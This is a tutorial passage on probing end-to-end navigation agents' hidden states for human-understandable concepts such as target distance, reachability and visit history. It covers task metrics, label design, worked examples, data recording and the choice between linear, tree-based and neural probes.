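# Probing Navigation Agents for Human-Understandable Concepts

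## Navigation agents, hidden states and probes

A navigation agent is a program that steers a real or simulated robot through a space towards a goal. Engineers traditionally built these programs from separate components for mapping the space, locating the robot on the map and planning its path. Many newer agents instead use a single neural network that turns camera images into movement commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once ("end to end"), usually by rewarding it for reaching the goal.

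Whatever a network of this sort retains about the room is in its hidden state, a vector of hundreds of unlabeled numbers. The network has no built-in map and no variable for the position of the sofa. Concept probing is a way to find out what the vector contains. Researchers pick a property that a person can state, such as whether the target object is in view, and test whether a second, much simpler model can predict it from the vector alone.

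### One step of an agent

The agents that Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, examined have about the plainest design in use, so they are good ones to learn from. At each time step the agent receives a camera image. A visual encoder, itself a neural network, compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers. Some of these agents had a ready-trained image network as their encoder, which the researchers left frozen; others had a small five-layer one that learned along with the rest. The goal goes through an embedding layer, which turns a category such as "bowl" into a vector of learned numbers. The network then joins the two vectors and passes them to a recurrent unit, which combines them with the hidden state from the step before:

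$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(h_{t-1}, [v_t, g]), \qquad \pi(a \mid h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)_a$$

Here $v_t$ is the encoded image, $g$ the goal vector and $h_t$ the new hidden state, which has 512 entries in these agents. At every step, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes how much of each entry's old value to keep and how much to overwrite. The long short-term memory (LSTM) is an older design with the same purpose. It carries two vectors forward, an output state and a cell state, so researchers studying an LSTM agent have to specify which of them they probe.

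The second equation is the policy. A linear layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights $W$ to get one score per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The simulator carries out the chosen action, the camera moves, and the cycle starts again. (A second linear layer estimates future reward, which matters only during training.)

Since the policy has no other input, anything that affects the choice of action at step $t$ must pass through $h_t$, but it need not be in a form that a person would recognise. The hidden state could hold something like "there is a doorway on the left" or only a tendency to turn left, and the agent might behave identically in both cases.

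*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2019) drew a distinction between static and dynamic representations that later work relies on. The visual encoder's output is static because it depends on only one image. The recurrent unit's output is dynamic because it can combine the present image with earlier images and actions. A single image can't show whether the agent has been in a spot before, so if the agent has that information, it is in the recurrent unit, which is a reason to probe that unit rather than the encoder. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) shows how well agents can navigate using memory without a camera. Its agents reached their goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar environments, while versions without memory almost never did.

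### Two tasks and two scores

Most probing studies of navigation use one of two tasks. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out both at a time when the field had many incompatible task definitions. In PointNav (their "PointGoal") the agent must reach a location given by coordinates. In ObjectNav ("ObjectGoal") it must find any object of a named category, such as a refrigerator, with no information about where one might be.

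ObjectNav is much harder than PointNav. A PointNav agent usually has a position sensor that tracks its progress towards the goal, whereas an ObjectNav agent has to search. Ye, Batra and colleagues note in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (2021) that an agent design that had nearly solved PointNav had a success rate of about 6% on ObjectNav. The difference also affects how to interpret a probe. Finding the distance to the target in a PointNav agent's hidden state is unsurprising, because the distance was among its inputs. An ObjectNav agent would have to work it out from images and memory.

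In both tasks the agent must end the episode itself. Anderson and colleagues insisted on a dedicated "done" action, so that an agent gets no credit for wandering past the goal. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal, but the required distance varies considerably. Anderson and colleagues proposed a default of twice the agent's body width, or 0.4 m for an agent 0.2 m wide. Ye and colleagues required their ObjectNav agent to stop within 500 steps, at a spot within 1 m of the object and from which it could view the object. For agents that follow written directions, the usual threshold is 3 m, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). Success rates from these different settings are therefore not directly comparable.

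The success rate takes no account of detours. Anderson and colleagues recommended a second score that does, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \frac{d_i}{\max(d_i, p_i)}$$

For each of $N$ episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $e_i$ is the efficiency of the route, which compares the length of the shortest possible path, $d_i$, with the length of the path the agent took, $p_i$. Suppose that in the first of two episodes the shortest path is 4 m, and the agent travels 5 m and stops at the goal, so it scores 4/5 = 0.8. In the second, it stops in the wrong room and scores 0. The success rate is then 0.5 and the SPL is 0.4.

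It helps to have both success rate and SPL, because agents that behave differently can have the same SPL. An agent that succeeds half the time by perfect routes has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as it needed to. The better ObjectNav agent of Dwivedi and colleagues had a success rate of 0.458 and an SPL of 0.23, and their better PointNav agent had 0.925 and 0.755. Dividing SPL by success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, about 0.50 for the first agent and 0.82 for the second, so the ObjectNav agent took long routes even when it reached its goal. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lengthen the path, so it doesn't lower SPL. An agent that spins before every move can still have a good SPL, which is a reason to count steps as well, as Dwivedi and colleagues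 did.

### What a probe is

A probe is a separate model that researchers train to predict a concept from the hidden state of an agent whose weights stay frozen. They run the agent through many episodes and record the hidden state $h_t$ and the concept's true value $c_t$ at every step. They then fit a function $f$ so that $f(h_t)$ is as close to $c_t$ as possible, and test it on episodes not used for fitting. For target visibility, $h_t$ would be the 512 numbers and $c_t$ a yes or no. If $f$ predicts visibility accurately in new rooms, the hidden state contains information about it.

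The function is usually simple. Ye and colleagues used linear decoders, which can only take a weighted sum of the entries. Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) uses a two-layer neural network, trained to reconstruct the current layout of a board from the activations of a model that follows navigation instructions. Part of that work uses a "blindfolded" model, which does not receive the current layout as input. If the probe can still reconstruct the layout, the model must have kept track of it internally.

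Every recorded step needs a true value of the concept, which a simulator can often provide. A simulator such as AI2-THOR, a collection of realistic virtual rooms from the Allen Institute for AI, must store the exact position of the agent and every object in order to draw a room. The agent never receives these positions, known as simulator metadata, but researchers can save them at each step and turn them into labels with a short calculation. Ye and colleagues labelled some 60,000 to 70,000 steps this way for training their decoders and about as many for testing them. Other concepts have to be labelled by hand because no simulator stores them. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) marked by hand which parts of an image ought to matter for the next move at 200 decision points.

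Simulator metadata are an easy source of labels, but they favour whatever a simulator happens to store, such as distances and positions. A notion such as "this looks like a dead end" is not easy to label.

### Decodable, used, complete

A study of this kind can address three questions: whether a concept can be decoded from the agent's hidden state, whether the agent uses that concept, and whether the list of concepts covers what drives the agent's behaviour. Evidence on one question does little to answer the others.

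A concept is decodable when a probe predicts it from the hidden state better than suitable controls do. The most common control is the same probe applied to an agent with the same architecture but random weights. Even a random network preserves some information from the image, so only the improvement over this control reflects training. A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. *LCLA* (2026) studies an agent that follows language instructions, and compares a "privileged" internal vector that serves as the teacher with the vector the agent predicts in its place. Linear probes recovered the goal's position perfectly from the privileged vector but hardly at all from the predicted one. Yet when the researchers fed both vectors to the same frozen action layers, the resulting steering directions agreed 84.3% of the time. The wheel commands agreed less closely (correlations of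 0.56 and 0.60), but the predicted vector clearly held much of the information needed for steering, in some form other than coordinates.

The more familiar worry is that a probe can detect a concept the agent doesn't use. For example, an encoder may carry the colour of the walls into the hidden state although no decision depends on it, and a probe for wall colour would then succeed. Makowski and colleagues raise a practical version of this problem, in which an agent fails at a task despite encoding the information it needed. To show that an agent uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept's representation and check whether behaviour changes as expected if the agent uses it. They can ablate the relevant units, for example by fixing each at its average value, or steer the agent by pushing its activations along the concept's direction.

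Even if a dozen concepts pass both tests, the agent may depend mainly on another that nobody thought of. Ye and colleagues remark that probing falls short when it is unclear what an agent might encode, and Dwivedi and colleagues concluded that their own list was probably missing concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a measure of how complete a list is, called the completeness score, which is the share of a model's performance above chance that can be recovered from the concept values alone. The score comes from work on classifiers, and studies of navigation agents have examined completeness less than the other two matters.

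### Where the method came from

Methods for matching a network's internal activations to human concepts developed in work on image classifiers. Network Dissection (David Bau and colleagues, 2017) labels individual units by comparing the image regions where each is active with hand-drawn outlines of objects. Net2Vec extended this to groups of units in 2018. In the same year, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. To find a concept's vector, a user supplies images that show the concept and images that don't, fits a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activations slightly along that vector raises the network's score for the class.

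Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment on whether this helps people. Fifty participants judged whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on the caption printed beneath it. With heat maps of the important pixels, 52% answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, but with TCAV scores nearly everyone did. The set-up was artificial and the concepts scored were the two possible answers, so the result somewhat overstates how useful the method is.

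Two conference papers from 2021 applied decoding to agents that move. Weihs and colleagues trained agents on a hiding game in AI2-THOR, then tested their recurrent state for information about free space and about objects that had gone out of sight. Ye and colleagues trained linear decoders for elapsed time and for the largest share of the view that the target had filled so far. In 2022, Dwivedi and colleagues introduced iSEE, the Interpretability System for Embodied Agents. It does not assume that concepts are linear in the hidden state, and it uses SHAP to look for the individual units that carry a concept. SHAP is a method from game theory that credits each unit with its average contribution to the probe's prediction. Because SHAP describes the probe and not the agent, iSEE also ablates the selected units and measures the decline in navigation performance.

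Researchers still often probe small recurrent policies. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) studies one with a field of view three squares wide, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes the cell state of one that pushes boxes. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a physical robot in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. The four agents that Makowski and colleagues examined are built on vision-language models, which are large networks pre-trained on images and text. These agents take a written instruction and a sample of past images, and their output is decoded into forward, left, right or stop. Their hidden state is the set of activations they recompute at each step. In one of them, every layer has 18,944 neurons, whereas the GRU had 512 units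 in total.

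## Choosing concepts and turning them into labels

A probing study starts from a list of concepts, and each concept needs a rule that gives it a value at each time step. For example, the concept "the way ahead is free" can become the label "a free grid point lies within 18 cm of the spot half a metre in front of the agent". The probe learns only the label, so where the label doesn't match the concept, a good score may show very little about the concept.

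Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) also found it hard to define a concept precisely in their earlier work on image classifiers, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, so they listed properties it should have. A concept should be meaningful on its own, and different people should attach similar meanings to it. Its examples should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts ("coherency"). It should also be important, meaning that it is necessary for the model to predict correctly.

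Probing an agent also requires a concept whose value varies, because a probe can't learn anything from a label that is always "yes". The agent must have had a way to find out that value. For example, AI2-THOR stores the agent's position as coordinates measured from a fixed origin in the scene, but an agent placed in an unfamiliar room can't know where that origin is. A probe for those coordinates would fail in new rooms however well the agent tracked its own movements.

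### Where candidate concepts come from

The most obvious source of concepts is the task's condition for success. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) recommends counting an episode as a success only if the agent issues a stop action, stands somewhere it could physically be and is close enough to the object. The last condition gives a concept to probe for, the distance to the target. The position condition holds at every step of an actual run, so its label would be constant. Dwivedi and colleagues required the target to be visible and within 1 m, so they recorded its visibility as well as its distance. An agent can hardly stop at the right moment without something that corresponds to these concepts, but it may be quite different from what the researcher had in mind. For example, the agent could stop once the target fills a certain share of the image, without representing distance in metres.

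To move safely, an agent needs to know where there is free floor. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a collision. In AI2-THOR, a move into a wall fails and leaves the scene unchanged, according to AI2-THOR's *environment state* documentation page, so the agent loses only one step, whereas a physical robot might damage itself. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* couldn't see free space. They bumped into walls and followed them, and nearly always reached their destinations.

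Another concept to probe for is whether the agent has been in a place before, since knowing this could help it search efficiently. A successful probe would be evidence of memory. But the concept's relevance depends on the task. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that visit history may be irrelevant to a PointNav agent, which has less to search for. Even an agent that does search could cover a room by keeping the wall on its left, without recording where it has been.

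Research on animals suggests bolder hypotheses, above all that a navigator builds a map. In Menzel's 1973 experiment, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food rather than retracing the route. Unlike most concepts on a list, hypotheses of this kind come with a behaviour that would support them. But the behaviour can have a simpler cause. Ants wander out in search of food and return almost straight, and biologists still disagree over whether insects form maps. To rule out landmarks and other alternatives, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* uses agents that sense only their own movement. The result may not carry over to ordinary agents, because the same researchers found no conclusive evidence of decodable maps in agents with a depth camera.

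Janny and colleagues took concepts from robot control. Their robot chooses a new velocity about three times a second and has to allow for where it will be when the command takes effect, so they probed for its future pose (position and heading) up to about six seconds ahead. They also probed for a 3 m by 3 m map of free and occupied floor, centred on the robot. Future pose needs no annotation, since the label for step $t$ is the pose recorded at step $t+\tau$. However, a robot's future pose depends on both how it responds to commands and which commands it will give. Janny and colleagues accept this and treat a low prediction error as evidence of both a model of motion and a plan. In a simulator where the agent jumps from one position to the next without momentum, a low error would be evidence only of a plan.

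The simulator also influences the list of concepts, because its ready-made labels take no extra work to record. After every action, AI2-THOR returns each object's mass, its materials and whether it is hot or cold. An agent that only has to find a bowl has little use for the bowl's temperature. Whether a room looks like a place where people keep bowls might matter a great deal to the agent, but the metadata has no field for that.

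Ghorbani and colleagues raise the same worry about image classifiers, that people may query the wrong concepts and can test only those someone has already labelled. When they extracted concepts automatically from one classifier, the most important one for recognising basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Similarly, an agent might find bowls by heading for worktops, and a concept list of distances and angles would miss this. With agents built on vision-language models, researchers can also take concepts from words the language model already knows, as Makowski and colleagues do, though a vocabulary has its own biases.

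### The iSEE inventory

Dwivedi and colleagues chose concepts related mainly to the success condition, safe movement and search. Their full list for an ObjectNav agent has 46 values per time step, 36 of them about reachability.

| Concept | Label at each time step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Target distance | Distance between agent and target | Number |
| Target bearing | Direction of the target relative to the agent | Angle |
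| Target visibility | Whether the simulator reports the target as visible | Yes/no |
| Target area | Percentage of the image's pixels that the target covers | Number |
| Distance from start | Distance between the agent and where it began | Number |
| Bearing from start | Direction of the starting point relative to the agent | Angle |
| Reachability | Whether the agent could stand at each of 36 surrounding points | 36 yes/no values |
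| Visited (location) | Whether the agent has been at this location before | Yes/no |
| Visited (location and rotation) | The same, facing the same way | Yes/no |
| Visited (location, rotation and tilt) | The same, with the camera at the same angle up or down | Yes/no |
| Collision | Whether the agent has bumped into something | Yes/no |

For a PointNav agent the target is a bare location, so visibility and pixel area drop out and 44 values remain.

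The target's pixel area covers cases that the visibility label misses, where the target appears in the image but is too far away to count as visible. The distance and direction from the starting point are included because an agent that knows them could avoid revisiting the same areas. The three visit labels differ in strictness. An agent that returns to a location but faces the other way sees something new, so "visited" could reasonably refer to the location alone or to the location and the agent's heading. With headings 30 degrees apart and the four camera tilts that the Allen Institute for AI lists, from 30 degrees up to 60 degrees down, the strictest label distinguishes 48 poses at each location.

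Dwivedi and colleagues moved collision to an appendix because none of the agents' hidden states predicted it well. AI2-THOR reports whether the last action succeeded, so a failed forward move is the natural label for a collision.

### The reachability label

The idea behind this label is that an agent should know where it can go. Turning that into yes/no values takes three steps.

First, the simulator lists every position that the agent can reach. AI2-THOR does this with a breadth-first search, which starts at one point on a square grid and keeps adding free neighbouring points until it finds no new ones. The search takes extra computing time, so AI2-THOR runs it only on request.

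The researchers then place three circles around the agent, with radii of 2, 4 and 6 grid steps, and mark a point every 30 degrees on each. With $g$ for the grid spacing, $(x, z)$ for the agent's position on the floor and $\psi$ for its heading, measured clockwise from the $z$ axis, the point at radius $r$ and angle $\alpha$ is

$$p_{r,\alpha} = \big(x + r g \sin(\psi+\alpha),\; z + r g \cos(\psi+\alpha)\big), \qquad r \in \{2,4,6\},\; \alpha \in \{0°, 30°, \dots, 330°\}$$

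Most of these points fall between grid points, so the last step is to find the nearest reachable grid point and check how far away it is. If $F$ is the set of reachable grid points, the label is yes when

$$\min_{q \in F} \lVert p_{r,\alpha} - q \rVert \le \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The threshold is $g/\sqrt{2}$ because no point on open floor is further than that from its nearest grid point. The furthest point is the centre of a grid square, which is half the diagonal, $g\sqrt{2}/2 = g/\sqrt{2}$, from each corner. A smaller threshold would mark some open floor as unreachable merely because it lay between grid points.

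In *iSEE*, their public release of activations and labels, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) call the nearest point straight ahead `reachable_R=2_theta=000`. The search finds every position the agent can get to by any route, so floor behind a sofa counts as reachable if there is a way round. The label therefore covers both open floor and floor behind an obstacle. These look nothing alike in a camera image, so the label isn't very coherent by Ghorbani and colleagues' criterion. The problem is smallest for the nearest circle of points, because there is little room for an obstacle between them and the agent.

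### One time step, worked by hand

This example uses an invented room with a 25 cm grid. The agent can stand at any grid point with $x$ from 0 to 3 m and $z$ from 0 to 2.5 m, except for nine points around a low coffee table, where $x$ is between 0.75 and 1.25 m and $z$ is between 1.5 and 2 m. The agent began the episode at (1.75, 0) and is now at (1, 1), facing the table along the $z$ axis. The target is a bowl on a sideboard at (2.5, 3), which the camera can see over the tabletop. The agent has just tilted its camera from level to 30 degrees down for the first time at this spot.

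The three circles have radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, and the threshold is $0.25/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.177$ m. The point straight ahead on the inner circle, (1, 1.5), is a blocked grid point. Its nearest free neighbour is 0.25 m away, so the label is no. At 30 degrees to the right, the point is (1.25, 1.433). The closest free grid point, (1.25, 1.25), is 0.183 m away, 6 mm over the threshold, so the label is also no. At 60 degrees, the point is (1.433, 1.25), only 0.067 m from a free grid point, so the label is yes. The labels for all 36 points are as follows, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

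| Radius | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° | 210° | 240° | 270° | 300° | 330° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for 0 degrees shows the problem with detours. The agent is facing a table, but the furthest of the three points ahead still counts as "reachable" because the agent could walk around the table to it. The zeros on the outer circle, behind the agent and to its left, mark points outside the free floor.

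The target bowl is 1.5 m to the right and 2 m ahead, so its distance is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2} = 2.5$ m and its bearing is 37 degrees. AI2-THOR's built-in distance is measured from the camera to roughly the object's centre, so it would be about 2.6 m with the camera 0.7 m higher than the bowl. If the bowl covers 450 pixels of a 300 by 300 image, its area is 0.5%. Its visibility is "no" because it is beyond the simulator's default distance limit of 1.5 m, even though it is in the picture.

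The starting point is 0.75 m to the agent's right and 1 m behind it, which gives a distance of 1.25 m and a bearing of 143 degrees. No move has just failed, so the collision label is "no".

The first two visit labels are "yes" because the agent was already at this location with this heading before the camera moved, and the third is "no" because the tilt is new. But the agent has only looked down, not returned from somewhere else. Any turn or tilt makes the simplest visit label "yes" at the next step unless the rule requires the agent to have left in the meantime, and Dwivedi and colleagues mention no such requirement. A failed move would make all three labels "yes". A probe could then do fairly well by detecting that the agent hasn't moved, which is much less interesting than detecting a memory of places.

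### Frames and angles

Every position needs a frame of reference. "The bowl is 37 degrees to the agent's right" is an egocentric description. An allocentric description would give the bowl's position relative to the starting point, and would stay the same as the agent moved and turned. An agent could represent one without the other, and a simple probe may be unable to convert between them. For this reason, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trains separate decoders for the two frames when it tests what a recurrent agent represents about its past and future positions.

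The right reference frame depends partly on how the agent receives its goal. The robot in Janny and colleagues' study receives the goal's coordinates at every step, but always relative to its starting position. To steer, it must work out where the goal lies relative to its current position, which makes the egocentric goal position a promising concept to probe for. But the researchers had trained the network, through an extra output, to make this quantity available to a linear layer, so a linear probe that found it would only confirm that the extra training had worked.

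Angles cause a simpler problem, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but very different numbers. Dwivedi and colleagues trained their probes for continuous labels to minimise squared error. If the label is a raw angle, predicting 359 when the truth is 1 counts as an error of 358 degrees. A probe that can't tell whether the target is 10 degrees to the left (350) or 10 degrees to the right (10) minimises its squared error by predicting 180, which is directly behind the agent. If angles run from 0 to 360, the jump from 360 back to 0 lies straight ahead, where a competent agent's target usually is.

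The standard remedy is to replace the angle $\theta$ with the pair $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, which changes smoothly all the way round. The bowl's bearing becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the starting point's becomes (0.6, −0.8). Janny and colleagues converted the angles their agent receives in this way, and *EDEN* (2025), a navigation system modelled on the mammalian brain, gives its agent a periodic code for heading. The same conversion works for labels. Dwivedi and colleagues give bearings in degrees and mention no conversion, so a low score for a bearing in their study could partly reflect the label. Bearing from the start also has no meaning at the first step and changes sharply while the agent is still close to where it began.

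### Thresholds and timing

AI2-THOR counts an object as visible if part of it is in the camera's frame, nothing blocks the line from the camera to it, and it is within a set distance. The default distance is 1.5 m, but researchers can change it. Three labels for target visibility could therefore give different answers for the same image. For a bowl 1.2 m away in plain view, "in the picture" and the simulator's default label would both be yes, while "visible and within 1 m" would be no.

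A label that combines visibility with distance is also hard to interpret. If a probe predicts "visible and within 1 m", the hidden state may contain information about whether the bowl is in the image, how far away it is, or both. Recording the two parts separately takes no extra work, because the segmentation image shows which pixels belong to the bowl. Distance can mean either the straight-line distance or the length of the path. The two differed greatly on one route in the building where Janny and colleagues tested their robot, and the robot failed on that route every time. On such a route, a probe could predict straight-line distance accurately even if the agent could not find its way to the goal.

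"The same location" also needs a threshold. AI2-THOR can snap the agent to the nearest grid point after every move, so two visits to a place have identical coordinates. With snapping off, an agent that turns in 30-degree steps ends up between grid points, and the researcher has to decide how close to an earlier position counts as a return.

Some labels should be split by circumstance. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested the memory of FloWM, a model that predicts what a camera will see in a room of sliding blocks. Their label was the exact cell a block occupied in a 33-by-33 grid centred on the agent, so a random guess would be right less than once in a thousand times. They scored blocks inside and outside the camera's field of view separately. Two probes of the same memory gave nearly the same result for blocks in view (96.5% and 95.7%), but 89% and 66% for blocks out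 of view. A single label for both cases would have obscured the difference between the probes on out-of-view blocks, where memory matters most.

The timing of a label can change what a probe tests. To study collisions, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* pairs each action's outcome with the hidden state one step later, after the agent has had a chance to detect that it didn't move as expected. Pairing the outcome with the state before the action, one row earlier in a table of recorded steps, would test whether the agent predicts the collision.

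### Concepts that overlap, and concepts copied from a sensor

Two concepts can be so closely related that a probe for one succeeds by means of the other. Distance from the start is a clear case in PointNav. If the agent began at distance $d_0$ from the target and is now at distance $R_t$, its distance from the start, $R_a$, follows from the law of cosines:

$$R_a^2 = d_0^2 + R_t^2 - 2 d_0 R_t \cos\varphi$$

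Here $\varphi$ is the angle at the target between the starting point and the agent. When the agent walks straight towards the target, $\varphi$ is 0 and the formula reduces to $R_a = d_0 - R_t$. Each metre closer to the target is then a metre further from the start, so information about one distance is largely information about the other.

Dwivedi and colleagues saw signs of this in a PointNav agent. The hidden unit most relevant to predicting distance from the start had almost the same value at every step, which is strange if it tracks progress. Two of the 20 most relevant units also carried information about the distance to the target. They concluded that the probe might be combining a constant with target information. Elapsed time could produce a similar overlap, since late in an episode an agent tends to be further from its start and more likely to be somewhere it has already visited.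 A simple check is to compute the correlations between labels before training any probe. If two labels are highly correlated, researchers can test whether one can still be decoded among steps where the other has the same value.

A sensor can also give the agent a concept directly. In PointNav, for example, the agent receives the target's distance and direction, and a probe could recover both even from the untrained agents of Dwivedi and colleagues. Inputs can also reveal a concept indirectly. If the distance to the target has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the place behind it is somewhere it was able to stand a moment ago. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest this is why a probe could predict reachability behind the agent with the camera image blanked out. Before adding a concept to the list, it makes sense to write down everything the agent receives and check whether a short calculation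 on those inputs would produce the label. If it would, the concept may still be worth probing, but a successful probe would be weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

### What would the agent do without it?

Importance is the only one of Ghorbani and colleagues' criteria that researchers can't check by inspecting labels. A simple substitute is to state beforehand what the agent would do differently if it lacked the concept.

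| Candidate | An agent without it would | Something else that could prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | Walk past the target, or stop when it isn't there | Recognising the furniture that usually holds the target |
| Target distance | Stop too early or too late | Target area in the image |
| Target bearing | Fail to turn towards the target after seeing it | A learned link from image position to turning |
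| Target area | Misjudge when a visible target is near enough | Target distance |
| Free space ahead | Try more moves that fail | Turning after each bump |
| Places visited | Search the same corner again and again | Following walls |
| Distance and bearing from start | Lose the goal, if it receives the goal's position relative to the start | A sensor that gives the goal relative to the agent |
| Collision | Keep pushing against an obstacle | Seeing that the image hasn't changed |
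| Map of the surroundings | Repeat its detours on a second trip | A memory of the successful turns alone |
| Future pose | Brake late and overshoot | Moving slowly |

The third column matters as much as the second. If the agent has another way to avoid the failure, it can navigate well without the concept, so a negative probe result is no surprise. The answers also vary by task. Distance from the start is a weak candidate for an ObjectNav agent, which has no goal coordinates, because it is hard to name anything that would go wrong without it. But the same information is essential for Janny and colleagues' robot, whose goal stays fixed relative to its start.

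Before running any experiment, researchers should write down how they expect the agent to behave without the concept. Dwivedi and colleagues found that removing reachability units made their ObjectNav agent succeed slightly more often, and suggested afterwards that it might have explored more. That may be right, but once the result is known, researchers can find an explanation like this for almost any change in behaviour. If they can't predict what an agent would do without a concept, such as the colour of the walls, that concept is better used as a control, whose removal should make no difference.

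## Recording the data, training the probe and setting controls

Researchers train a probe on recorded steps, so the recording needs many examples of every label. A skilled agent provides few examples of some labels because it takes much the same route each time, seldom bumps into anything and rarely revisits a place. Thousands of its steps may contain only a few collisions.

Dwivedi and colleagues had a person steer through the rooms. The person explored each room completely, bumped into things on purpose and returned to old spots, for up to 500 steps per episode. This gave 59 episodes in the training rooms, averaging 480 steps, and 42 in the validation rooms, averaging 470. The probes were fitted on the first set, about 28,000 steps, and tested on the second, about 20,000. The researchers then forced eight models, a trained and an untrained version of each of four agents, along these paths.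 At every step the simulator carried out the person's action, and the model received the resulting image and updated its hidden state. Since every model received the same images, a difference between two scores can't come from one agent having taken easier routes.

The drawback of using human paths is that they put each agent in situations it would not have reached by itself. Training shaped the hidden state for the sequences of images that the agent's own behaviour produces, so an agent that never circles back has had little practice at representing a return. The agent may therefore encode a concept on its own routes even if the probe fails on the human paths, and it may rarely have that information when navigating freely even if the probe succeeds. Some agents also receive their own previous action as an input, and on a forced path that would be an action they hadn't chosen.

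*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* reverses the arrangement. The trained agent follows its own path, and the researchers walk an untrained agent along it for comparison. Collisions aren't rare in that study, since its agents have no camera. Some concepts can only be tested on the agent's own paths. For example, Janny and colleagues probed the hidden state for the robot's pose over the next six seconds, and it can't contain a plan for those seconds if someone else chooses the actions. For other concepts, a sensible compromise is to fit the probe on human paths and also test it on a smaller set of free runs. A large drop in the score on the free runs would suggest that the agent encodes the concept differently, or not at all, when it is in control.

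### Splitting by room

Neighbouring steps are very similar. The agent typically moves about 25 cm or turns by 10 to 30 degrees per step, so consecutive images usually overlap, and the recurrent unit keeps part of the old hidden state. If researchers assigned steps to the training and test sets at random, step 200 of an episode might be in one and step 201 in the other. A flexible probe could then label a test state by copying the label of the most similar training state.

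Splitting by episode removes that problem but leaves another. Two episodes in the same kitchen have the same furniture, so a probe that can tell from the hidden state where in the kitchen the agent is could recall which points were reachable there and score well without finding any general representation of free space. The test rooms should therefore be new to the probe, and preferably to the agent too, since the score may otherwise partly reflect what the agent memorised about them in training. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* used test scenes that were new to both. However, the researchers used the same validation scenes to decide when to stop training their map decoder and to score it, which can raise the score slightly. The decoder for the untrained agent had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two agents is more reliable than either score alone.

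The similarity of neighbouring steps also makes a test set smaller than it looks. Suppose the probe's errors at neighbouring steps have a correlation of $\rho$, which shrinks by the same factor with each further step. Then $n$ steps give an average about as precise as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, 20,000 steps carry about as much information as 510 independent ones, so a standard error calculated from 20,000 would be roughly six times too small. It is safer to resample whole rooms, recalculate the score each time and report how much it varies. Researchers can also record fewer steps per episode and more episodes. The blind agents' map decoder used 30 evenly spaced steps from each training path.

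### Three kinds of probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state $h$. For a yes/no concept, the logistic version squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$\hat c = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(c = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The collision probe for the blind agents is a logistic regression. Its input has 3,072 entries because the agent's LSTM has three layers, each with two 512-entry vectors. The researchers trained the probe on a million steps, after rescaling every entry to the same average and spread so that a large weight would indicate an important entry.

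Gradient boosted trees add up the outputs of many decision trees:

$$\hat c = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \eta\, f_m(h)$$

Each tree $f_m$ is a branching series of tests such as "is entry 10 above 0.3?", with a number at the end of every branch. The factor $\eta$ keeps each tree's contribution small, which leaves errors for later trees to correct. Dwivedi and colleagues trained a separate set of trees for each concept, with each tree up to ten tests deep. They chose trees partly because SHAP values can be computed exactly for them. Training and testing took eight seconds. But a tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 endings, or one for every 27 of the 28,000 training steps, so these probes have ample capacity to memorise the training data.

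A small neural network puts a layer of intermediate units between the hidden state and the answer:

$$\hat c = W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

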